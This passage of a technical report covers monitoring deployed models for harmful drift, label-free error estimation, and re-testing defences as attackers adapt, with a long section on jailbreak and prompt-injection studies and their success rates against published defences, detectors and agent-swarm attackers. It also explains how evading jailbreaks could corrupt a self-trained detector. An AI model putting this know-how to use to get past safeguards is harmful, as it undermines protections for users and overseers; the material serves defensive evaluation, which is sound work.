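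They compared this monitor with two drift detectors, one tracking the inputs and the other tracking the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. They set all three to give false alarms in 5% of windows on an ordinary channel, then tested them under other conditions. They counted a window as harmful if the model's error was at least 1.5 times its usual level and harmless if it was at most 1.2 times.

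| Monitor | Alarms in harmful windows | Alarms in harmless windows |
|---|---|---|
| Error on withheld pilots | 82% | 9% |
| Drift in activations | 58% | 34% |
| Drift in inputs | 38% | 31% |

An input-drift alarm was therefore only slightly more likely when the model was failing than when it was working well. In some conditions it was less likely: the input detector raised alarms in 43% of windows on one harmless type of channel, but in 13% of windows on a channel where the model's error was severe. Averaging over five windows improved the error monitor's alarm rates to 96% in windows where the model was failing and 8% in harmless windows. But it also raised the drift detectors' alarm rates in harmless windows, to 60% for activations and 53% for inputs, because more data makes a drift detector more likely to detect a change whether or not the change is harmful.

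These results come from simulations with a small model, and the exact percentages depend on the mix of channels. A bank also has no close equivalent of the pilots. Still, the comparison is unusually clean because the researchers knew the true error in every window.

The study also shows that relying on an accurate error estimate can make results worse. When the researchers used the pilot error to choose between their model and a conventional method, the average estimation error fell slightly. But in one test the receiver failed to decode 33% to 39% of data blocks, compared with 16% to 17% if it had always used the conventional method. The model's errors were smaller but did more damage to decoding. An owner should monitor the outcome that users depend on, or check that the chosen measure tracks it.

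In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) reviewed 94 studies and concluded that many shifts are harmless and that some failures produce no detectable shift. They also describe alert fatigue among engineers who receive too many alarms. Leest and colleagues (2026) report that drift measures correlate only weakly with actual loss of performance. Losing a whole group of inputs may have little effect if the model hardly uses them, while a slight delay in updating one important input may do a lot of damage.

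The loss of accuracy also depends on the model. In Almansour and Tonguz's tests, the same change in photographs lowered the smallest network's accuracy by almost 14 points and the most robust network's by about 7. A detector that compared only the photographs would give the same result for both networks.

Even correct drift alarms do not always help. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) examined models that keep learning from a stream of data. The number of correct alarms correlated significantly with the model's error in 14 of 29 set-ups, and in 12 of those, more correct alarms went with higher error. This finding was sensitive to how the researchers matched alarms to drifts, so it is weak evidence that frequent alarms cause harm, though it more strongly supports the conclusion that a detector's score for finding drift is a poor basis for choosing a detector.

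### Estimating error without labels

A more direct approach is to estimate the error rate itself. The simplest methods use the model's confidence. Suppose the payment screen assigns four payments fraud probabilities of 0.90, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.01, and flags only the first. If the probabilities are accurate, the expected number of errors is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.36, an error rate of 9%. The expected number of frauds is 0.90 for the flagged payment and 0.26 for the other three, so the estimated recall is 0.90/1.16, or 78%.

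This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 20% of payments scored 0.20 are fraudulent. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, note that deep neural networks tend to be overconfident, often more so when one class is rare. A single correction for the whole dataset can be right on average but badly wrong for the rare class. They correct the scores separately for each class before estimating accuracy, F1 or ROC-AUC.

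A model that is calibrated at release may not stay calibrated. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compared average confidence with a method based on optimal transport, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. As the mix of the model's predictions moved away from the training data, the estimates from average confidence deteriorated more than the transport-based ones, most of which stayed within 10 percentage points of the true error rate. That might be accurate enough to detect a collapse, but not to tell a bank whether its error rate has risen from 2% to 4%. The method also uses the mix of labels in the training data as its reference, which seems risky where that mix can change, as it does in fraud.

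Comparing a model's predictions with those of a second model can help detect a decline without correct answers. Models that fit the training data about equally well tend to agree on familiar cases and may disagree on unfamiliar ones. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses such disagreement to look for shifts that make a model worse while ignoring harmless ones. This approach assumes that the models won't all make the same mistakes, because disagreement doesn't reveal errors they share. If two models that sort cases into two classes are each wrong on 10% of cases, and both are wrong on 8%, they disagree on only 4%.

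To reduce shared errors, the owner can choose a second model that was trained differently. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the deployed model's predictions with those of a foundation model, a large model trained on very broad data, and uses the result in place of the missing labels. The paper reports substantial improvements over methods that rely on the deployed model alone, whose biases grow when the data shift. The benefit presumably depends on whether the foundation model's training covered the field. For example, a general model may recognise unusual photographs more reliably than unusual payments.

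Another approach reweights the labelled cases recorded at release so that they resemble current data. Suppose the bank's model is wrong on 5% of payments made by phone and 1% of all others, and phone payments grow from 20% to 40% of the total. Giving the old phone payments more weight to match raises the estimated error from 1.8% to 2.6%. This technique, called importance weighting, assumes covariate shift, which means that the mix of inputs has changed but the probability of each answer being correct for a given input has not.

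Optimal transport can also be used for this purpose. It pairs each new case with a similar labelled case and copies the label. This method instead assumes that the recorded inputs have changed but the outcomes have not, which would suit a fault in a data feed. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues tested both techniques on a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. They simulated a change in customers' behaviour, a fault that replaced half the customers' activity records with zeros, and a combination of the two. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1, on a scale of 0 to 1.

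| What changed | Assuming F1 is unchanged | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Data feed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each technique was accurate when its assumption held, but less accurate than assuming no change when it did not. When both changes happened at once, assuming no change gave a better estimate than either technique. The paper's own method models the two sources of change separately, which generally improved the estimates. However, engineers must already know what changed in the data feed to use it, and finding that out is closer to diagnosing the cause of a decline than to detecting one.

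An owner with a long history of labelled data can try to learn how drift affects accuracy. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains a second system on past labelled datasets, using how far each had shifted and how accurate the model was on it. The system then predicts accuracy on new data from the shift alone. Its predictions will be reliable only if future shifts resemble past ones.

None of these methods can detect concept drift that leaves the inputs looking the same, as when fraudsters imitate honest customers. Without new labels, the methods' estimates would not change.

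### Repeated tests and false alarms

Monitoring repeats the same test many times, which makes a false alarm much more likely. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If the bank runs one independent test a week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%. Testing many inputs has the same effect. With 20 independent inputs, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first week is about 64%.

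The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a false alarm among the tests. To keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole year to 5%, the bank would run each weekly test at a significance level of 0.05/52, or about 0.1%. An increase in error would then have to exceed about 3.1 standard errors, instead of 1.6, to raise an alarm. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* found that the correction greatly reduced false alarms but often made the detectors less sensitive.

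Most monitoring has no planned end, so the allowed probability of a false alarm can't be divided by a fixed number of tests. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, consider giving test number t a share of 6/(π²t²), since these shares add up to 1 over an infinite series. With a total of 5% and weekly tests, the test in week 52 would have to run at about the 0.001% significance level.

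Correcting for repeated tests in this way is too strict if each test uses all the data collected so far, because it ignores the similarity between successive results. Leaving out the correction, however, makes errors too likely. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated data with a constant average and calculated a standard lower bound on that average that should be wrong 10% of the time. The bound had that error rate when they checked it once, but when they recalculated it as data accumulated, the chance that it had been wrong at some point quickly rose above 10%.

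### Tracking the error with a few labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas solve the problem with a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability. An ordinary 95% bound is reliable for one sample size chosen in advance, but a 95% confidence sequence has at most a 5% chance of ever being wrong, no matter how often someone checks it or when they stop.

Their monitor tracks risk, the average of a loss chosen by the owner. The loss can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, or any other measure with a fixed maximum. The owner also sets a tolerance, the increase in risk that would be acceptable, and the monitor works in three steps:

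1. From labelled cases at release, calculate an upper bound, U, on the original risk.
2. As new labels arrive, update a lower bound, L, on the risk since release.
3. Raise an alarm when L is greater than U plus the tolerance.

Suppose the bank measures an error rate of 2% at release, with an upper bound of 3%, and sets a tolerance of 2 percentage points. The alarm then goes off when the lower bound of the measured error passes 5%. A measured error of 7% with a lower bound of 4.5% does not trigger it. If the error stays at 7%, more labels will narrow the margin until the lower bound passes 5%.

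The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities. This guarantee doesn't assume a particular kind of shift in the new data, and it allows labels to arrive in delayed batches. But the labelled cases must represent the cases the bank cares about, so the guarantee would not hold if labels came only from flagged payments.

The monitor measures only the loss, so it does not raise an alarm for harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested it on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them did not consistently push the error past this limit, but moving the digits within the image did, although to a person that change looks like the mildest. A drift detector with enough data would presumably have raised an alarm for all three.

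The monitor averages the risk over the whole period since release, so a long good record can hide a recent decline. If the bank's error rate is 2% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 10%, the average takes 17 more weeks to pass 4%, and allowing for chance would make the delay longer.

The bank could start a new monitor every week and act on the first alarm from any of them, but it would then get occasional false alarms. If each monitor has a 1% chance of ever giving one, the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 weeks. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related method to harmful shifts and finds that the expected detection delay is shorter for larger increases in risk.

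A much older technique, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, also gives recent changes their due. It keeps a running total, G, that grows when the error is above its baseline by more than a set allowance and never falls below zero:

G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + error_t − baseline − allowance).

With a baseline of 2%, an allowance of 1 point and weekly errors of 2%, 5%, 6% and 5%, the weekly totals are 0, 2, 5 and 7. If the alarm threshold is 6, the alarm comes in the fourth week. Good weeks before the decline have no effect because the total stays at zero.

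Setting the threshold for CUSUM can be hard, as Darabi and colleagues found in their wireless study. They aimed for a minimum average time between false alarms and met that target in 113 of 135 tests. Most of the failures occurred when the error was usually small but occasionally very large, which their formula did not account for. After they changed the formula and doubled the calibration data, they met the target in all 135 tests.

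### Combining a few labels with many predictions

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) supplements a small number of expensive labels with predictions, which take little compute. A second model predicts the correct answers for all recent cases, and the monitor counts how often the deployed model disagrees with those predictions. The resulting error estimate is biased because some of the predictions are wrong, so a small random sample with true labels is used to estimate the size of the bias.

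Suppose the predicted error is 4% across all of the week's payments. On a random sample of 500 with true labels, the predicted error is 5% and the true error is 7%. The predictions understate the error by 2 percentage points on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole week is

4% + (7% − 5%) = 6%.

The correction also accounts for chance variation in the sample. The sample's predicted error was 5%, compared with 4% overall, so it probably contained slightly more than its share of difficult payments. The 7% error measured from the labels alone is therefore likely to be a little high.

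The estimate is unbiased even if the second model is poor, but its precision depends on how well the predicted errors match the real ones. The sample contains 35 real errors and 25 predicted ones. If 20 payments are in both groups, the margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.2 from the labels alone. If the groups share no payments, the margin is 3.0 points, which is worse than using the labels alone.

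Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply both predicted errors by a factor, η, which controls how much the estimate relies on the second model. When η is 1, the formula is the one above, and when η is 0, it uses only the true labels. The monitor sets η based on how closely predicted errors matched true errors in earlier data. It can't use the current batch, because choosing η to suit the same data would bias the result. The corrected estimates then go into the same kind of confidence sequence that Podkopaev and Ramdas use, with the same limit on false alarms.

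The improvement in their tests was modest. In one test, they gradually added noise to a classifier's input images, with one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones at each time step. The average error passed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, and the version using only labels raised it at about step 800. A monitor using no labels never raised the alarm during the test.

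In another test they monitored a language model that began to receive questions it couldn't answer. The average error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with predictions and 530 without. Alarms came sooner with a better second model, after an average of about 450 steps with the strongest of the five they tried and 509 with the weakest. These figures are for a total false-alarm probability of up to 25%, which is generous, and a lower cap would delay every alarm.

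A decline in the payment screen's accuracy is harder to detect because fraud is rare. A random sample of 500 payments contains about five frauds, which is enough to estimate overall error but too few to conclude much about the share of frauds missed. The bank could instead label more of the high-scoring unflagged payments and weight the results, as in the earlier audit. But a payment with a 1% chance of being audited counts 100 times, and the bounds in a confidence sequence widen as the largest possible loss from a single case grows. *PinSieve* caps extreme weights, which limits this effect but introduces some bias. The bank will need even more labels if it wants a separate estimate for each group of customers.

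## Re-testing resistance to attack as attackers adapt

Even with perfect labels, the bank could measure only how its payment screen performs against the fraud that people are currently attempting. To learn how the screen would perform against someone who had studied it and was trying to get past it, the bank needs someone to attack it deliberately, and to do so again as attackers improve.

### How the catch rate hides adapted fraud

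Suppose some fraudsters discover a method that the model catches only 10% of the time, while it still catches 90% of other fraud. If the new method accounts for a share a of all fraud, the overall catch rate is

0.9 × (1 − a) + 0.1 × a = 0.9 − 0.8a.

With 1,000 frauds a week, this gives:

| Share of fraud using the new method | Frauds missed per week | Overall catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 90% |
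| 2% | 116 | 88.4% |
| 10% | 180 | 82% |
| 50% | 500 | 50% |

The new method would get through nine times out of ten in every row, including the first, where nobody has tried it yet. When it accounts for 2% of fraud, the fall in the catch rate is still within the margin of error for a single week. At 10%, the bank sees a modest decline that could easily be mistaken for ordinary ageing. The catch rate becomes alarming only after the method has spread, and the bank may see this late because labels for missed frauds are the slowest to arrive.

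The catch rate can also rise without any improvement in the model. Suppose the model catches 90% of ordinary fraud but only 10% of fraud adapted to evade it. If adapted fraud falls from half of all fraud to a tenth because the fraudsters have moved on to another bank, the overall catch rate rises from 50% to 82%.

Investigators can group confirmed frauds by method and calculate a catch rate for each group, which exposes weak spots sooner. But this covers only methods that criminals have already used. The bank also needs testers who invent new methods and try them on a copy of the system with made-up accounts.

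### What a re-test should specify

A static test uses attack examples fixed in advance. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the defence responds and changes method. Most of the recent measurements concern two kinds of attack on language models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer requests it is meant to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that a third party hides in material an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of its user. The same test designs can be used for a system that screens payments, although the percentages measured on language models don't apply to it.

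The tester has to state what the attacker knows, because this can affect the result a good deal. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish attackers who can inspect a model's internals, those who see its scores and those who see only its final answer. A fraudster normally sees only whether a payment went through, though a former employee might also know the cut-off. In the paper's tests, one defence failed in 76% of cases against an attacker who knew nothing about it, and in 95% against one who knew its published design and code.

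The number of attempts an attacker gets matters at least as much. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested several defences on two small models that anyone can download. The static test used one fixed prompt for each of 300 harmful behaviours. In the adaptive test, a second language model had up to ten attempts at each behaviour and could read the replies. The table gives the results for one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B.

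| Defence | Attack success, one fixed attempt | Attack success, up to ten adaptive attempts | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% |
| Marking the user's text as data | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% |
| Both, plus a check of the reply | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |

The combined defence helps in both tests, lowering attack success by 24 percentage points in the static test and by 29 in the adaptive one. But the static test gives a badly wrong estimate of the remaining risk. On the other model, it also ranks two defences in the wrong order.

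Most of the increase came from repeated attempts. The attacker's first attempt succeeded about as often as the fixed prompts, within 7 points. On a sample of 100 behaviours, an attacker who never saw the replies still succeeded on 70 against the undefended model and 41 against the combined defence. For the bank, this suggests that limiting the number of tries may protect more than hiding the reason for a refusal.

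To find out how often an attack succeeds over many attempts, a tester has to run that many attempts, because the rate can't be reliably calculated from the success rate for one. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Opus 4.5, against which prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rate would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The real figures rise more slowly, presumably because some cases are much harder than others.

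Every re-test should also include the measure in the last column of the table. A payment screen that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would also block every legitimate payment. The bank should measure attack success and the false-positive rate at the same cut-off, or it could mistake a stricter setting for a better defence.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks against 12 published defences for language models. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

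Two defences that rely on carefully worded instructions let through as little as 1% of the attacks in a static benchmark but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. A model trained to resist known prompt injections let through 2% of the static attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. Three of the four filters that screen text for attacks missed more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, missed 71%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a filter can still stop unsophisticated attackers, but that adding more filters doesn't solve the problem.

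More than 500 people joined an online competition to break the defences, which were also tested with automated attacks. On a selected subset of cases, at least one participant succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. The automated search alone would therefore have missed weaknesses that people could find. The result does not show that one expert would beat the program, because it compares the program with the combined successes of a crowd.

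The study is a limited guide to everyday risk. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, and did not measure the resources needed to break it. They also followed each defence's own benchmark where they could, so the percentages are not a ranking of the defences.

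A weaker attack gives a lower success rate against the same defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful static attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive one. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. The defences that had looked strongest in static tests included PIGuard and the model trained to resist prompt injections, and their adaptive rates went no higher than 50%. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is loose, but the success rate clearly depends on the attack as well as the defence.

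### A defence outside the model

The 12 defences all depend on a model recognising or resisting an attack. Ordinary software can instead restrict which actions are allowed, whatever the model outputs. A bank does this when its payment system enforces a transfer limit regardless of the fraud score.

Narisetty and colleagues tested a defence of this kind called Progent, which uses a set of rules to check every action an AI agent tries to take. A language model writes and updates the rules, and ordinary code enforces them. They ran a small agent on simulated banking, messaging and office tasks and planted malicious instructions in the material it read. They also wrote an adaptive attack aimed at the model that writes the rules. The table gives averages over three runs.

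| Tasks | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent held, but this is much weaker evidence than the failures of the other 12 defences. The attack was a single hand-written template tried on one weak model, and the researchers did not use automated search to improve it. The office tasks don't test Progent, because the attacks failed there even without it. Without those tasks, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%. On the banking tasks, the adaptive attack succeeded nearly twice as often as the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues treat that difference as noise, but three runs are too few to tell whether it is.

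The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average, which suggests it was a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues think its wording may have made the agent less likely to obey. They did not run the same attack on the undefended agent, which would have helped to settle this. Their company builds security tools on the same approach, although they are candid about these limits.

Progent also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%, and it required about 15 times as many language model calls per task.

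*RAISED* (2026), which describes another defence against prompt injection, sets a good example of how to interpret a failed attack. The researchers tried an adaptive attack that learns from its successes, but against most combinations of model and defence it had no successes to learn from. They did not report this as robustness, reasoning that a failed search is not evidence that no attack exists. A tester can guard against mistaking a failed attack for robustness by first confirming that the attack works on an undefended copy of the system.

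### Ten months of jailbreaks

Adaptive tests measure how far a determined attacker can get at one moment. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied how a jailbreak detector gradually becomes outdated as the jailbreaks in circulation change. Their detector is a small language model that classifies each prompt as a jailbreak or harmless before the chatbot reads it.

Their data run from February to December 2023. The 19,650 harmless prompts are real requests to a public chatbot. About 900 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from online forums and similar sites, and the researchers checked these by hand. They generated the other 3,000 from archived copies of a website where users shared jailbreaks and voted on them, drawing ten for each day. Each draw was equally likely to favour jailbreaks with many votes, as a casual user might, or those gaining votes fastest, as a user following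 the latest trends might. Only 76 different jailbreaks from the website met their criteria, so the same ones recur many times with different harmful requests attached. The changes in popularity therefore reflect real votes on the website rather than recorded use of the jailbreaks.

A detector trained on the first month's data and not retrained missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Piet and colleagues call this concept drift, although the mix of prompts changed and they assume that the correct label for any given prompt stayed the same.

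They then retrained the detector every week on its own labels. The current version classified all the new prompts, and the researchers added those prompts to the training data as if every label were correct, then trained the next version. With the cut-off set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, the fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period. The self-trained one caught 99.7%, the same as a detector retrained on correct human labels.

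Self-training worked because jailbreaks changed slowly. Last week's detector still recognised nearly all of this week's jailbreaks, so nearly all of its labels were right. It worked less well when the detector started with one week of human-labelled data instead of a month. In that case, with a cut-off that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, weekly self-training caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, while a detector that was never retrained caught 98.0%. Self-training every two months caught 96.3%, and weekly retraining with human labels caught 99.8%. Retraining on only the most uncertain half of the new prompts to save money also removed the benefit. Piet and colleagues ran these variations only once, so the small differences mean little, but they give no reason to expect self-training to help in every case.

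A separate system looked for jailbreaks unlike anything in the training data by checking prompts' effects rather than their wording. When the chatbot gave a harmful reply, the system extracted the reusable part of the prompt, without the specific request, and tried it with ten other harmful requests. If the replies covered at least five kinds of harm, the system flagged the prompt as a jailbreak.

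This system was less accurate than the self-trained detector on familiar jailbreaks. While flagging 1% of harmless prompts, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies and 81.5% of all attempts. But it did much better than the self-trained detector on two automated attacks that were absent from the training data. Of the prompts that produced harmful replies, it caught 51% for one attack and 79% for the other, compared with 10% and 14% for the self-trained detector. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert analysts to new attacks, so they can add examples to the detector's training data. They consider its false alarms too frequent for automatic retraining. At 1%, a service with a million harmless prompts a day would get 10,000 false alarms daily.

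All of these results assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't design jailbreaks to evade it. This assumption is especially important for self-training, because a jailbreak that gets past the detector enters the next training set labelled as harmless, and the next version learns to let it through. Slow drift produces few such mistakes, but an attacker with a reliable way past the detector would produce many, and weekly retraining could then make the weakness worse.

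The rise from 0.2% to 5.5% is therefore an estimate of how much the detector ages when no one is working against it. Piet and colleagues also tested PromptGuard, a widely used detector from Meta, which missed 13.1% of their jailbreaks. When Nasr and colleagues attacked a version of PromptGuard adaptively, they succeeded more than 90% of the time. They used prompt injections rather than jailbreaks, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure the effect of adaptation. Still, a bank that tracked only the slow decline could badly underestimate what a determined attacker could do.

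### Expert time and the cost of a search

Attack success rates become uninformative as they approach 0% or 100%. For example, testers may always break two models eventually but need more effort for one than the other. Measuring effort, which Littlewood and colleagues proposed as a measure of security in 1993, can show that difference.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, this took 10 minutes of expert time for one model and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, for another released six months later. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

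The 40-fold figure compares two models, so it doesn't show that either became harder to attack after release. The expert broke the earlier model with an attack that was already public, and the 10 minutes exclude the time somebody else spent inventing it. The later model required a new attack. If that attack became public, the next person might need only minutes. Expert time therefore measures the effort needed for the first breach, and an owner should expect later breaches to take less time once the method is known.

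Progress was also uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies describes a model that took experts about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from half an hour to 5 hours. Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". Both the talk and the report attribute the gains mainly to companies' investment in safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, models' general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in their robustness.

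Attackers have since improved as well. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert time may no longer be the right way to measure how hard an attack is.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, measures cost in dollars. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on several companies' models in June and July 2026. The team made 1,000 attacks by randomly combining known techniques, and an experienced tester put together 500 more. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

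| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference on Grok 4.5, where 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with about 6% of the random attacks. An update can also make a model more resistant in one area without protecting it in others. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but in every other area, as many or more were universal on the newer version.

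The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound for this kind of search. The tests excluded attacks that adapt to the model, which Timm and colleagues note can be especially effective against the most robust models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore describes the leaderboard as a floor and says that having no universal jailbreak does not certify a model as secure.

The counts also depend on the automated judges that decided whether each attack had worked. Compared with human labels, the judges wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of successes. If those rates applied to every reply, a jailbreak that truly worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. The real number of universal jailbreaks may therefore be higher. An owner who changes judges between tests should score the old replies again with the new judge, because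 the change could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the system.

### Better attackers against an unchanged model

A model can become less robust to attack even when the model itself stays the same. The clearest evidence comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), which used Gemini models as both attackers and targets. In each of 100 simulated tasks, a team of 16 AI agents shared notes while trying to make the target take an action unrelated to its user's request. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the target resisted the first 150 attempts.

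| Target | Attacker: 3.6 Flash | Attacker: 3.7 Flash | Attacker: 3.8 Flash | Attacker: 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 |

Each row shows how one target's resistance changes as attackers improve. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted the oldest attacker 79% of the time and the newest 31% of the time, with no change to its weights. Each column shows how successive models perform against one attacker. Gemini 4 Argon is much more robust than its predecessors, but its resistance to the strongest attacker dropped from 87% to 66% when that attacker had the full 320 attempts.

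It scored perfectly against the other three attackers, but the strongest attacker succeeded in 13% of tasks. When an attacker fails 100 times out of 100, the margin of error reaches only about 3%. That margin covers only chance in the sample, so it doesn't account for attackers the testers have not yet tried.

Attackers also became much more successful with experience. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted the strongest attacker in 35% of tasks when the attacker had no stored strategies, but in only 5% when it could save and reuse what had worked in earlier tasks. A bank that allows only a few tries per account should therefore also test against an attacker who applies what they learn from one account to the next.

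These figures probably overstate the danger to Google's products. The researchers turned off the defences that normally surround the models, and they tried to provoke actions that were harmless in themselves, so a model might have refused a plainly harmful one. But static tests and human testers would have made the models look much safer. Kurakin and colleagues report that static attacks stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. By autumn 2026, attacks that people had devised in a public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. A year earlier, the human participants in Nasr and colleagues' study had outperformed automated search. Since the stronger method can change within a year, a re-test should include both human testers and automated search.

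The bank can build a table like this for its payment screen by keeping a working copy of each model it releases and a secure archive of every attack it has tried. It should run the archived attacks whenever it changes the model, the rules or the surrounding software. It should also run new attacks when a stronger method becomes known, and at fixed intervals because attackers may improve without anyone announcing it.

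Keeping the old model lets the bank tell a stronger attack from a weaker defence. Suppose the archived attacks succeed 10% of the time against both the original model and its replacement, while a new method with the same budget succeeds 60% of the time against the original and 40% against the replacement. The replacement resists the new method better than the original does, so the rise from 10% to 40% comes from the stronger attack. Someone who compared only the 10% measured at release with the 40% measured now would blame the replacement and might go back to the original.

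## Tracking privacy loss as models are updated and attacks improve

A stronger attack can also reveal more personal data from an unchanged model. Updating the model adds two more risks. When the bank releases a new version of its payment-screening model, anyone who kept the old version can compare the two and learn about the data that changed. And each time the bank trains on the same customer's payments, the new model may reveal a little more about that customer, even if no single version reveals much.

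### Two attacks and a mathematical limit

Membership inference determines whether someone's record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with a certain disease, this reveals the person's diagnosis. Training-data extraction recovers the record itself, for instance when a language model reproduces a private letter word for word.

Differential privacy limits how well any such attack can work against one person. The owner adds random noise during training, so that the result would be almost as likely if one record had been different. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, give the standard definition. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results, the training process M must satisfy

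P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. At ε = 0.1, one record can raise that probability by a factor of at most 1.105. The number δ is roughly the chance that privacy loss is much greater than ε, so it should be tiny.

S can be the set of models that would lead an attacker to conclude that a certain customer was in the data. The share of members an attack correctly identifies is then at most e^ε times the share of outsiders it wrongly identifies as members, plus δ. If an attack wrongly identifies 1% of outsiders, it can correctly identify at most 1.1% of members when ε is 0.1, but up to 55% when ε is 4. This limit also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

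The protection depends on what counts as one record. If ε = 0.1 covers a single payment, the guarantee for a customer with 100 payments in the data weakens to ε = 10, because ε adds up across the customer's records.

### The cost of 52 retrainings

Suppose the bank retrains every week for a year, always including the same customer's data, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 each time. By simple addition, the customer's total ε is 52 × 0.1 = 5.2.

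Simple addition assumes that every release reveals as much as it possibly can, and always in the same direction. In fact, the noise makes some releases misleading, and these partly cancel the others. The advanced composition theorem takes this into account. For k trainings, and a small extra failure probability δ′ that the bank chooses to accept,

total ε = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)).

With δ′ = 0.00001, the first term is 0.55 and the second is 3.46, for a total of about 4.0. The table repeats the calculation for other periods. Its last column uses the smaller of the two totals.

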